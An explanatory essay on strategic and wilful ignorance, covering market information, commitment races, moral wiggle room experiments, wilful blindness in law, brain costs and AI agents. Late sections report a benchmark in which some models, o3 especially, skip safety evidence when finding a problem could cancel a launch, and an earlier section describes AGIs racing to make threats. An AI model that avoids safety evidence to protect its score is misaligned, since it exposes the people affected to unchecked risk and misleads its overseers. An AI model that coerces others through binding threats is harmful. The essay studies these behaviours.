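Dealers solve the problem mainly by sharing what they know, through certificates and warranties. If a seller can prove that a car is good, and good cars sell for $9,000 and bad ones for $2,500, her average gain is $750 again. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if the dealer knew as little as the customer. Buyers may be more willing to trust a woman selling her late uncle's car if she has clearly never driven it.

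Information can also destroy a bargain without giving either side an advantage. Hirshleifer made this point about insurance in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose two neighbours farm opposite banks of a river, and one bank will flood this year. Each thinks their own bank has a 50% chance of flooding. The farmer on the dry side will have a harvest worth 100, and the other a harvest worth 4. Both dislike risk, and their utility from a harvest is the square root of its value.

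| | Harvest each ends up with | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree to share before any news | 52 | 7.21 |
| They hear which bank will flood before they can agree | 100 or 4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |

Once the farmers know which bank will flood, the lucky one has no reason to share. Without sharing, each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is 6, the same as from a certain harvest of 36. Each would therefore give up as much as 16 of the 52 they get by sharing to keep the forecast from arriving early. The forecast is free, true and available to both, and no one has deceived anyone.

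The harm depends on timing. If the farmers sign their agreement first, the same forecast can't hurt them, and it may help if it gives them time to move their animals. Likewise, someone considering a genetic test may want to buy life insurance first. A law that stops insurers from asking about results protects people who have already taken the test, but it puts insurers in the position of Akerlof's car buyer, because people with bad results have more reason to buy insurance.

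Not knowing a partner's costs can also encourage the partner to invest. Suppose a customer wants a part that is worth 10 to him. It would now cost a supplier 12 to make, so they don't trade. If she spends 0.5 on new tools, her cost will fall to 8 with probability 3/4 and to 4 with probability 1/4. The customer then makes her a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If he can see her costs, he offers just enough to cover them. She expects this and knows she would never recover the 0.5 the tools cost, so she doesn't buy them and both get nothing. If he can't see her costs, he can offer 8, which she will always accept, and gain 2. Or he can offer 4, which she will accept a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 1.5. So he offers 8. She then makes a profit of 4 a quarter of the time, an average of 1, which leaves her with 0.5 after paying for the tools. He gains 2 because he couldn't see her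 costs.

A contract signed in advance at a price of 8 would work just as well, and the customer could then inspect her accounts without harm. His ignorance is useful when such contracts are impractical. Workers paid by the piece face a similar problem if their employer cuts the rate whenever he sees how fast they can work. They may deliberately work slowly, and he might get more work from them if he couldn't time them.

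### What knowing something says about a person

Other people may also use what a person knows to judge her character. Suppose a host discovers that a guest knows what is in a private drawer. He thinks that 20% of guests snoop, that a snoop would know the contents half the time, and that a discreet guest would find out by accident 5% of the time. The probability that this guest is a snoop is then

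0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%

If she doesn't know, the probability is about 12%. A discreet guest who sees the drawer open therefore has a good reason to look away, even if the contents would interest her and her host wouldn't mind her knowing them. He might also mind simply because he wants his affairs to be private. Bostrom counts that as a separate reason for ignorance, since the guest would then have to satisfy her host's wishes, however sure he was of her character.

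Not looking can also show loyalty. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate Without Looking* (2015). In a version with invented numbers, a woman gains 1 from each round of a partnership. The partnership has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, so she can expect to gain 10 in total. In each round she can cheat, which would end the partnership. Cheating usually gains her 2, but one time in ten it gains her 20. She can find out which amount it is before she decides.

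If she checks how much she would gain by cheating, she will cheat when the gain is 20. Suppose her partner gains 1 from each round in which she is honest and loses 15 if she cheats. If she checks, he averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 per round, so he should leave as soon as he sees her checking. If she never checks, her average gain from cheating is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, which is less than the 10 she would lose, so he can trust her. She therefore does better if he can see that she doesn't check.

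There is some evidence that people choose not to know things in order to seem trustworthy. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues let people check the cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. People checked less when others could see whether they did, and observers placed more trust in helpers who hadn't checked than in those who had. Many people likewise trust a friend less for asking how long a favour will take before agreeing to it.

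Courts prefer jurors who haven't read about the case, partly because a juror who has might give the news reports too much weight. The parties and the public also have to accept the verdict, and they may not trust a juror who read the reports, even if she set them aside. A juror's ignorance is valuable partly because other people can check it more easily than they can check her fairness.

An official may be useful to a government because he doesn't know something. In April 1961, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, denied that the United States was behind air raids on Cuba. He could do so sincerely because officials in Washington had not told him the truth. His ignorance was meant to help them, but the denial was soon shown to be false, and his own reputation suffered. An official may also want to stay uninformed so that he can escape blame, which is a form of wilful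 ignorance.

### Agents whose reasoning others can inspect

People can usually hide what they know, but they find it hard to prove that they don't know something. An agent whose reasoning others can inspect, as they might inspect a computer program, can prove this but can't keep what it knows secret. A shopkeeper like this could never get the 3 that comes from learning the winner secretly, and any fact she learned might change how others treated her.

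If the lender could see that she was intelligent enough to work out the winner from public records, he would refuse to lend for the same reason as if someone had told her. An agent can therefore lose a partner by being visibly clever as well as by being visibly informed, so Bostrom's qualification about transparent agents applies to cognitive enhancement as well as to information.

Transparency also has advantages, because the shopkeeper could prove that she hadn't heard a tip and so avoid suspicion of having listened in secret. If the lender could also inspect her plans, and she couldn't change them afterwards, she could show him that she would spend the loan on stock whatever she knew. She would then get 2 even if she knew the winner. Transparency about knowledge is therefore most harmful to an agent who can't also show her plans and commit to them.

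The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers how powerful AI systems might use such abilities in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). One system might hand a negotiation to another program bound by instructions that the other side can audit. It could then promise to cooperate if, and only if, the other side had made the same promise. But the Center warns that AI systems could also use binding commitments to lock in incompatible demands.

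### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents may be in a hurry to commit if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if she expects them to give in. She will also give in to a credible threat herself, since by then resisting would only make things worse. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

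His example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she does, 0 if both do, and −10 if they crash. If she sees her rival throw his steering wheel out of the window, she has to swerve and gets −1. He throws it out only because he expects her to see it, so he would have no reason to do it if he knew she was driving with her eyes closed.

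Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other before committing, not on the clock. If, before committing, an agent works out that her rival will commit, perhaps just by thinking hard about him, she has to adapt to his commitment as if she had seen him make it. This gives her a reason to avoid learning about him until she has made her own commitment.

But her rival has the same reason to commit, and if both throw out their steering wheels without looking, they crash. Suppose each driver can either commit this way at once or wait, and both will swerve if both wait. If c is the probability that her rival commits at once, committing is worth (1 − c) − 10c to her and waiting is worth −c, so committing is better whenever c is below 1/10. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 10% of the time and they crash in 1% of their games. Each gets −0.1 on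 average, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither could commit.

Kokotajlo worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He imagines two AGIs that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Each regards a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas for a fair share, both well known in bargaining theory.

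The formulas can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose A and B have 100 units of something to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them shares in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 67 and B demands 50, which is 17 more than there is to divide, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

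One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that thinking of a better commitment takes time, and each agent fears that the other will commit in the meantime. As a group, the agents would gain by learning more before they commit, but each may gain individually by committing while still ignorant.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo doubts that this will carry over to AGI. People can't bind themselves to take revenge just by deciding to, but a program could do so by altering its own code, and others might be able to verify the change. A powerful AGI might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do fight when no authority restrains them, and he would like AGI to be less prone to this than people are.

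A further objection is that an agent who falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other foolish arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but doesn't think we should count on it. He describes his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and he isn't certain the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 LessWrong post, proposes that a superintelligent AI could refuse to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment. The rival would then gain nothing by committing early to influence it. But the two could still make incompatible commitments, and within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal could keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

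In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a way to limit the damage. An agent can sometimes accept an offer she considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to profit from making it. In the example, B thinks A deserves 50, and A demands 67. If B accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, A can expect slightly less than 50 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than B considers fair. If A sincerely believes that 67 is fair, they still reach a deal nearly three times in four, instead of never. B has to adopt this policy before she learns what A will demand, and A has to know about it, so it is still a commitment. But it requires far less agreement about what is fair, and a mistake does much less harm than it does when both sides have committed never to give way.

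## Do agents stay ignorant to escape an obligation?

Suppose a landlord suspects that the boiler in one of his flats leaks carbon monoxide. If an inspector confirms the leak, the landlord will have to pay for a new boiler. If he then did nothing and a tenant died, he couldn't claim he hadn't known. So he doesn't call an inspector. This is wilful ignorance, meaning deliberate ignorance that serves to escape blame or an obligation.

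The landlord stays ignorant so that he can keep his money and still have an excuse. His motive differs from that of a patient who dreads a test result and wants comfort, or a driver who throws out her steering wheel to change what her rival does. By his own standards he may be better off not knowing, but his tenants bear the risk.

### Moral wiggle room

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how much money she and a stranger will each receive. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had each dictator choose between two options, A and B. The stranger's payment depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

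| Option | Dictator gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

One group of dictators knew that their interests conflicted with a stranger's, and 74% of them chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

A second group saw only their own payments and knew that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button, for free, to find out which one they were playing, but 44% chose without clicking. In the version where interests conflicted, only 37% of this group chose B, half the share in the first group. Everyone in that version who hadn't clicked took the $6, while 75% of those who had clicked chose B.

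If the dictators in the first group had shared because they cared what the stranger got, dictators in the second group should have wanted to click. Suppose one dictator values each dollar the stranger gets at 50 cents. Another doesn't care about the stranger's money, but she would feel guilty about knowingly leaving someone with $1 to gain $1 herself, and for her that guilt is as bad as losing $2.

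| | Cares what the stranger gets | Wants to avoid guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes A, knowing that interests conflict | 6.50 | 4 |
| Takes B, knowing that interests conflict | 7.50 | 5 |
| Takes A without looking | 7.50 | 6 |
| Looks, then takes the better option | 8 | 5.50 |
| Value of looking | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Both women share when they know that interests conflict, so we can't tell them apart by the first group's choices. But one would pay up to 50 cents to look, and the other would pay as much to avoid looking. Dana and colleagues concluded that much of the generosity in such experiments comes from people who feel compelled to give and would rather not be in that position. They called the freedom that uncertainty gives these people "moral wiggle room".

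People might also have skipped the button because clicking took effort and delayed their payment, or because doing nothing felt more innocent than doing something. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested these explanations by having each dictator open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments. Both choices took the same effort. The dictators also took their money from envelopes in private, so the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% chose not to know. When interests conflicted, seven of the nine dictators who had to know chose B (78%), compared with two of the nine who could avoid knowing (22%), but these groups were tiny.

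### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Much larger samples support the basic finding. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of people avoided information they could easily have had, and that the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and her colleague Margarita Leib describe this as a fall from 55% to 39%. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), eight of the 22 articles in the analysis were unpublished, which reduces the risk that it includes only studies that found an effect.

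From these totals, we can estimate how many of the people who stayed ignorant would have shared if they had known. Of every 100 people, about 55 share when the researchers tell them the consequences. When people can choose whether to look, about 60 do, and about 38 of those 60 share. So about 17 of the 40 who stayed ignorant would have shared if someone had told them.

Vu and Leib also examined why people don't look. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to share than people who had no choice about knowing. They argue that if everyone who stayed ignorant had been confused or distracted, looking would have been unrelated to generosity. They conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect themselves from their own judgment.

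The 7-point difference is weaker evidence than this suggests. Vu and Leib say it also rules out indifference as the only cause, but indifference could produce it. A selfish person will take the $6 whatever it does to the stranger, so she has no reason to click for the answer. People who click will then be more generous than average, even if nobody wants an excuse. Indifference can't explain why generosity falls, because an indifferent person takes the $6 in both settings. The fall comes from the 17 people who would have shared if told, and we can't tell from the 7-point difference whether they wanted an excuse or weren't paying attention.

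Experiments that change what people gain or lose by staying ignorant provide better evidence. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, review studies in which some people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which is hard to explain by inattention. In other studies, people who would otherwise have left the information hidden readily looked at it once ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. But how experimenters present the choice also matters a great deal. Fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined.

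A July study, *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), questions how much of this behaviour is about excuses. The same people made three kinds of choice. In the first, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they divided it between two charities, where one option gave more in total and the other was fairer. In the third, one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other. Some of the payments were hidden each time, but people could reveal them.

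| Choice | Stayed ignorant | Why someone might not look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self or charity | 22.5% | Wanting an excuse, avoiding a hard choice, or inattention |
| One charity or another | 20.4% | Avoiding a hard choice, or inattention |
| Better or worse for a charity | 13.5% | Inattention |

People ignored the payments almost as often when they had nothing to gain. The option to stay ignorant also changed their choices by about as much, 12 points in each of the first two cases. This suggests that many people stay ignorant to avoid a hard choice or because they aren't paying attention.

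tho Pesch and colleagues also looked at what each person did across the three cases. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake, 41% came from people who did so only in that case. About half of these people (52%) had shared when all the payments were visible and were selfish when they could avoid looking. This is the full pattern of someone who wants an excuse, and it accounts for about a fifth of the decisions to stay ignorant. The true share could be higher, since someone who was inattentive in one case might still have wanted an excuse in another. Another 43% were selfish in both settings, so they had no use for the information.

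In 14 studies using close versions of the original game, Grossman and Hua found that between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. Some studies, including one in Norway, found that the option to stay ignorant had no effect on generosity. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (2024) found that about two-thirds of American participants avoided the information, whether or not the stranger supported their party. When participants could avoid it, selfish choices rose by 32 percentage points towards someone from their own party and by about 21 towards someone from the other. People may therefore favour their own side partly from a sense of obligation that they are glad to escape.

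The guilt-averse dictator knows that she chose not to look, so it is unclear how ignorance can excuse her in her own eyes. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, explain this with a model in which a person judges her own character by her actions, much as an observer would. In the estimate above, 17 of the 40 people who don't look would have shared if they had known. Someone who doesn't look can therefore believe there is a 43% chance that she is a person who shares. If she looked and took the $6 anyway, she would know that she isn't. Not looking leaves her with a worse self-image than sharing would, but a better one than knowingly refusing to share.

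### Wilful blindness in law

Many crimes require knowledge. A person who brings drugs into a country in someone else's suitcase may be guilty only if she knew they were there. Without some further rule, this requirement would reward ignorance. Suppose a courier earns $1,000 for carrying a suitcase of drugs over a border, customs officers have a 10% chance of opening it, and a conviction would be as bad for her as losing $50,000. If she knows about the drugs, the job is worth $1,000 − 10% × $50,000 = −$4,000 to her. If ignorance were a complete defence, the job would be worth $1,000 as long as she never looked inside.

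Courts have closed this gap by treating wilful blindness, the legal term for this kind of ignorance, as a form of knowledge. In the English case *Regina v. Sleep* (1861), the judge held that a man could be guilty of possessing naval stores if he knew they were government property or "wilfully shut his eyes to the fact". The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he hadn't known what was in the compartment, and there was evidence that he had deliberately avoided finding out. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction.

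The Supreme Court set out a general test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about patents. A subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The court ruled that this was wilful blindness, for which a person or firm must

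1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The test excludes people who were careless and people who knew of a risk but did nothing to avoid learning more. It would probably exclude most of the dictators too, because they thought the chance of a conflict was 50%, which may not count as high, and they did no more than leave a button unpressed. Whether the landlord meets the test depends on how strongly he suspects a leak and whether he does anything to stay ignorant, such as telling his plumber not to mention the boiler.

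Courts have usually justified the doctrine by saying that someone who is wilfully blind is as culpable as someone who knows. The legal philosopher David Luban argued in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) that this depends on the person. He distinguished foxes, who plan a wrong and arrange their own ignorance as a defence, from ostriches, who are too weak to face the truth. He considered a fox at least as bad as someone who acts knowingly, but thought an ostrich's guilt depends on whether she would have gone ahead if she had known. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch likewise defends equal treatment only when the failure to find out was itself a serious enough breach of duty.

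A jury would find Luban's question hard to answer, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if she had known. Tho Pesch and colleagues could observe something close to this, because they saw the same people choose with and without the information. Of those who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, roughly half behaved like ostriches, who would have done the right thing if they had known, and most of the rest would have acted selfishly anyway. If defendants are similar, treating them all as if they had known will be too harsh on many. But the stakes in the experiment were small, and people who share a few dollars when they know the facts may not give up a large profit.

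Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in both American cases, first as an appeals judge and then on the Supreme Court, where he objected on different grounds, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a law by analogy. A legislature could meet his objection by making wilful blindness a separate offence. It could set the penalty lower than the one for acting knowingly, but high enough that the courier would still be worse off for staying ignorant.

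### Do AI models check before they act?

An AI system that acts for others can also face situations where looking for a problem might oblige it to stop. In the September preprint *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used a benchmark called SAFE to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each prompt gave the model a professional role, such as a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned 0. Before deciding, the model could inspect some safety evidence or skip it and launch at once. The scenarios varied in five ways:

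- **Field:** healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery.
- **Probability of a problem:** 10%, 40% or 70%.
- **Severity:** four levels, from a mislabelled setting to a bias against a protected group.
- **Cost of inspecting:** 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a mandatory review that might cancel the project.
- **Form of the evidence:** a report on offer, a report that might exist in the records, or loose background material.

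These combine into 900 scenarios, and each model went through all of them five times. When the evidence was a report the model could choose to inspect, Opus did so 96% of the time, Sonnet 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%.

A separate 50-scenario test was designed to distinguish avoiding a cost from avoiding a duty. Some prompts said that the model would have to address any problem it found before launch. Others added that this might delay or cancel the project.

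| Share of runs in which the model inspected | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix problems | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Free, duty and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The price of inspecting deterred every model, but the duty alone deterred only o3 much. When inspecting cost 60 points, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, 47% and 92% of the time respectively. Tafveez suggests that the wording may have made inspection seem like a required procedure.

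Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly responding to costs and threats to their score, and that this is evidence against strategic ignorance. For o3, the two explanations are less clearly distinct, because a duty usually deters people by being expensive to fulfil. The landlord would call an inspector if new boilers were free. Suppose a problem has a 40% chance of existing and causes a failure only one time in five. Launching with the problem is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 points on average. If the model skips the inspection, its expected score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. If it inspects and has to cancel whenever it finds the problem, its expected score is 60. A model that only maximized points would therefore give up as many as 20 points to avoid inspecting, for much the same reason that the landlord avoids an inspection.

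### How much the evidence was worth

An ideal agent would compare the price of inspecting with its value. Suppose every problem causes a failure and every inspection finds it. If there is a problem, inspecting lets the agent cancel and get 0 instead of −150. If there isn't, it changes nothing. So

Value of inspecting = 150 × [probability of a problem]

| Probability of a problem | Value of inspecting | Prices worth paying |
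| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15 points | 0 and 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10 and 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 points | All four |

On these assumptions, the agent should inspect at two of the four prices when the probability is 10% and at all four when it is 70%, so its inspection rate should rise by 50 percentage points. The rate rose by only 13 points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet. Opus nearly always inspected.

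The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a mislabelled setting is unlikely to make a launch fail, however probable the mislabelling is. If only the two more serious levels caused failures, the ideal rise would be 25 points, not far above Sonnet's 21. The models' strong response to severity is harder to justify. Sonnet inspected 98% of the time when the possible problem was the most serious kind. But a failure lost 150 points whatever caused it, so a 10% chance of a problem never made inspection worth more than 15 points. Judged by points alone, Sonnet inspected too often in these cases. It may have given weight to the harm a biased system would do to people, which the scoring left out.

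Tafveez also had another AI model classify the reasons that the four models gave. Nearly all the reasons described weighing costs and benefits, and none of the reasons for skipping presented ignorance as an advantage. This is weak evidence about why the models skipped, because the prompts supplied numbers to compare and the stated reasons didn't always reflect what changed a decision. When Tafveez took cases that Sonnet had skipped and raised the probability of a problem to 70%, over 90% of Sonnet's explanations included the increase, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases. Presenting loose background material as a report changed between 48% and 80% of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but the explanations often didn't include the change in presentation.

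The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed. It covers only four models from two companies. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios in the duty test because models had tended to skip inspection in them, so the percentages there don't show how often models would skip it in general. The points were hypothetical, and the models may have recognized that they were taking a test. Most importantly, every prompt included the option to inspect something and the cost of doing so. An AI agent on a real project would first have to notice that evidence was missing and think of looking for it.

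## How do the reasons differ between humans and artificial agents?

The models that Tafveez tested gave up hypothetical points for safety evidence. Animals give up energy, time and offspring for knowledge, and developers use electricity and hardware to give an AI system knowledge. Because these tradeoffs differ, a good reason for a person to stay ignorant may not apply to a machine.

### What a brain costs

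An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at about the age of five, the brain uses more than 40% of the energy a child needs in a day, and that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most energy. The brain uses nearly all of this energy even when a person isn't thinking hard. Concentrating on a hard problem adds only a few per cent, so deciding not to think about something saves time but hardly any energy.

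Biologists have measured some of these disadvantages of intelligence in fruit flies. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies that were good at remembering which of two foods had tasted bitter. They reported in 2003 that the descendants learned better than ordinary flies, but that their larvae did worse when competing for scarce food. In 2005 they found that flies that had just formed a long-term memory died sooner when deprived of food and water.

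Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies whose brains differed in size by about 9% in only two generations. Females with larger brains did better on a learning test that involved numbers, but the larger-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In a later experiment with a predator, larger-brained females survived better than smaller-brained ones, but larger-brained males did not. The benefits of a larger brain may therefore outweigh the drawbacks only where an animal faces enough problems that intelligence can help solve.

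Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, put such costs into a version of Good's theorem. They replace utility with reproductive value, an animal's expected contribution to future generations, and subtract a cost c for gathering information. They show that looking has a value of −c when it can't improve what the animal does. This happens when only one action could save the animal, when there is only one thing it could see, or when it can't respond to what it sees. Ignorance can be better even when none of these conditions holds, because the benefit of looking only has to be smaller than c.

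Suppose a feeding bird loses 1 unit of food each time it looks up, and a look saves it 100 units if a hawk is near. On average, a look is worth 100 times the chance of a hawk, minus 1. At midday, when the chance is 0.5%, the bird should keep feeding, although a look might save its life. At dusk, when the chance is 3%, a look is worth 2 units. But even at dusk, the bird loses food and sees no hawk on 97% of looks, so a bird that judged by its typical experience might stop looking. Field and Bonsall point out that an average can mislead in this way about what usually happens.

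Field and Bonsall also suggest a new explanation for sleep. They think that unresponsiveness may have come first, at times when paying attention was not worthwhile, and that sleep's other functions evolved later. Biologists usually assume that sleep does something vital for the body and that animals become unresponsive because this function requires it. Field and Bonsall have not tested their idea.

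Forgetting may be useful too. Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that brains actively erase memories, and that this helps animals adapt when the world changes and generalize from past events without fitting every detail. Similarly, the baker with four weeks of sales records might read too much into the last four Tuesdays if he remembered each one perfectly.

### Does the sea squirt eat its brain?

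Bostrom uses the sea squirt larva as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence, but he cites no source, and the biology is only partly right. The tiny, tadpole-like larva swims without feeding for a few hours or days, then glues its head to a rock or another surface. In *Ciona*, the best-studied kind, the larva's central nervous system has fewer than 200 neurons, some of which help it sense light and gravity. After it settles, it absorbs its tail and breaks down most of these neurons.

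Bostrom says the sea squirt digests its cerebral ganglion, but that is the name of the adult's brain, which the animal builds during the same metamorphosis. Takeo Horie and colleagues reported in 2011 that supporting cells in the larva's nervous system survive and produce neurons for the adult. The sea squirt therefore replaces a brain suited to swimming with one suited to filtering food from water. It still has a brain, but it has lost abilities it no longer needs, as Bostrom's argument requires.

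The common shrew may be a better example. Javier Lázaro and colleagues X-rayed the same wild shrews at different times of year and reported in 2017 that their braincases shrank by about 15% from summer to winter, then partly regrew in spring. A smaller brain probably saves energy when food is scarce. Both animals do this because of natural selection, not because they decide to.

### What it costs to run a model

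Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses the same amount in about 43 seconds, which is often less time than a person would need to write the answer. Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and a long task with many steps uses far more than a typical request.

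Unlike a person, a language model uses more energy the more it thinks, because it has to compute every additional word of reasoning. Its operator therefore has a direct financial reason to limit its thinking. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But running the best models of the day had become more expensive, because developers had raised scores partly by using costlier models that reason for longer.

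Falling prices can make it sensible to stay ignorant for now. An analysis that is worth $20 but costs $50 isn't worth buying today. If prices keep falling at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, it will cost $5 to $10 in a year and be worth buying then, provided the decision can wait. By contrast, a person who puts off learning to read a balance sheet for a year will still need about as many evenings to learn it.

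### Comparing the reasons one by one

| Reason for ignorance | Humans | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and time | Thinking takes little extra energy but a lot of time | Each step of reasoning costs money, but the price is falling |
| Storage | Memories fade, and refreshing them takes time | Files are cheap to keep, but a model can use only so much text at once |
| Copying of skills | Each person has to learn a skill afresh | A developer can copy a trained model |
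| Emotions about news | Dread, hope and suspense | No clear evidence of such feelings, but a score can reward not finding out |
| Inspection by others | Others can rarely verify what a person knows | Developers can read its records and test copies of it |
| Access to advisers | Good advisers are often slow, scarce or expensive | It can consult other models in seconds, but may not know which to trust |

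The largest difference is probably that artificial agents can be copied. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 units of effort to learn and is worth 500 to anyone who has it, so no person should learn it. If a developer trains one system and runs 1,000 copies, the copies together gain 500,000 for the same effort. Bostrom adds that advanced software agents might download skills and swap memories. Much knowledge that takes too much effort for any one person to learn could therefore be worth having for a population of such agents.

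Emotions may matter less for machines. But an AI system that only maximizes its score can avoid bad news without dreading it, for example when finding a problem would oblige it to cancel a launch.

An agent that others can inspect may even give up resources to stay ignorant. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who wants only paperclips. Some researchers have analysed her program and can predict her perfectly. At the end of the game, she can hand over one paperclip or keep it. If they predicted that she would hand it over, they have already given her 100. They will tell her their prediction before she decides, unless she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing it.

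The reasoning is the same as in Schwarz's "Newcomb Revelation". If Sia hears the prediction, she will keep her last paperclip, and because the researchers will have foreseen this, she will end up with nothing. If she follows evidential decision theory, she will pay to remain ignorant, because she will then hand the paperclip over and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A resolute Sia could hear the prediction, hand over the paperclip as planned, and end up with 99. People often fail to keep to such plans, but a programmer might be able to build an agent that always keeps to them and so wouldn't need to pay for ignorance.

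### Agents that overlook the answer

An AI agent can also remain ignorant because it fails to follow up on something it has seen. Tafveez's benchmark couldn't detect this because every prompt pointed out the evidence. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested for it by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them while working. On two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. On the third, a help page listed a command and noted that it would return the complete solution.

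| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The ranges cover three models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, saw the AppWorld command in 97.5% of runs and used it in 0.5%. Changing the file's name made little difference. In one SWE-Bench test, the name identified the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first, but the agent used the file in only 7% of runs.

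To find out why agents ignored a solution, Engländer and colleagues had one of the three models, GLM-4.7, classify what it and gpt-oss-120b had written after seeing a solution they didn't use. Across the benchmarks, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution in 50% to 99.6% of these runs, and in most of the rest it mentioned the solution and moved on. A preference for working independently appeared in at most 4.9% of the runs on any benchmark, and suspicion of a trap never appeared.

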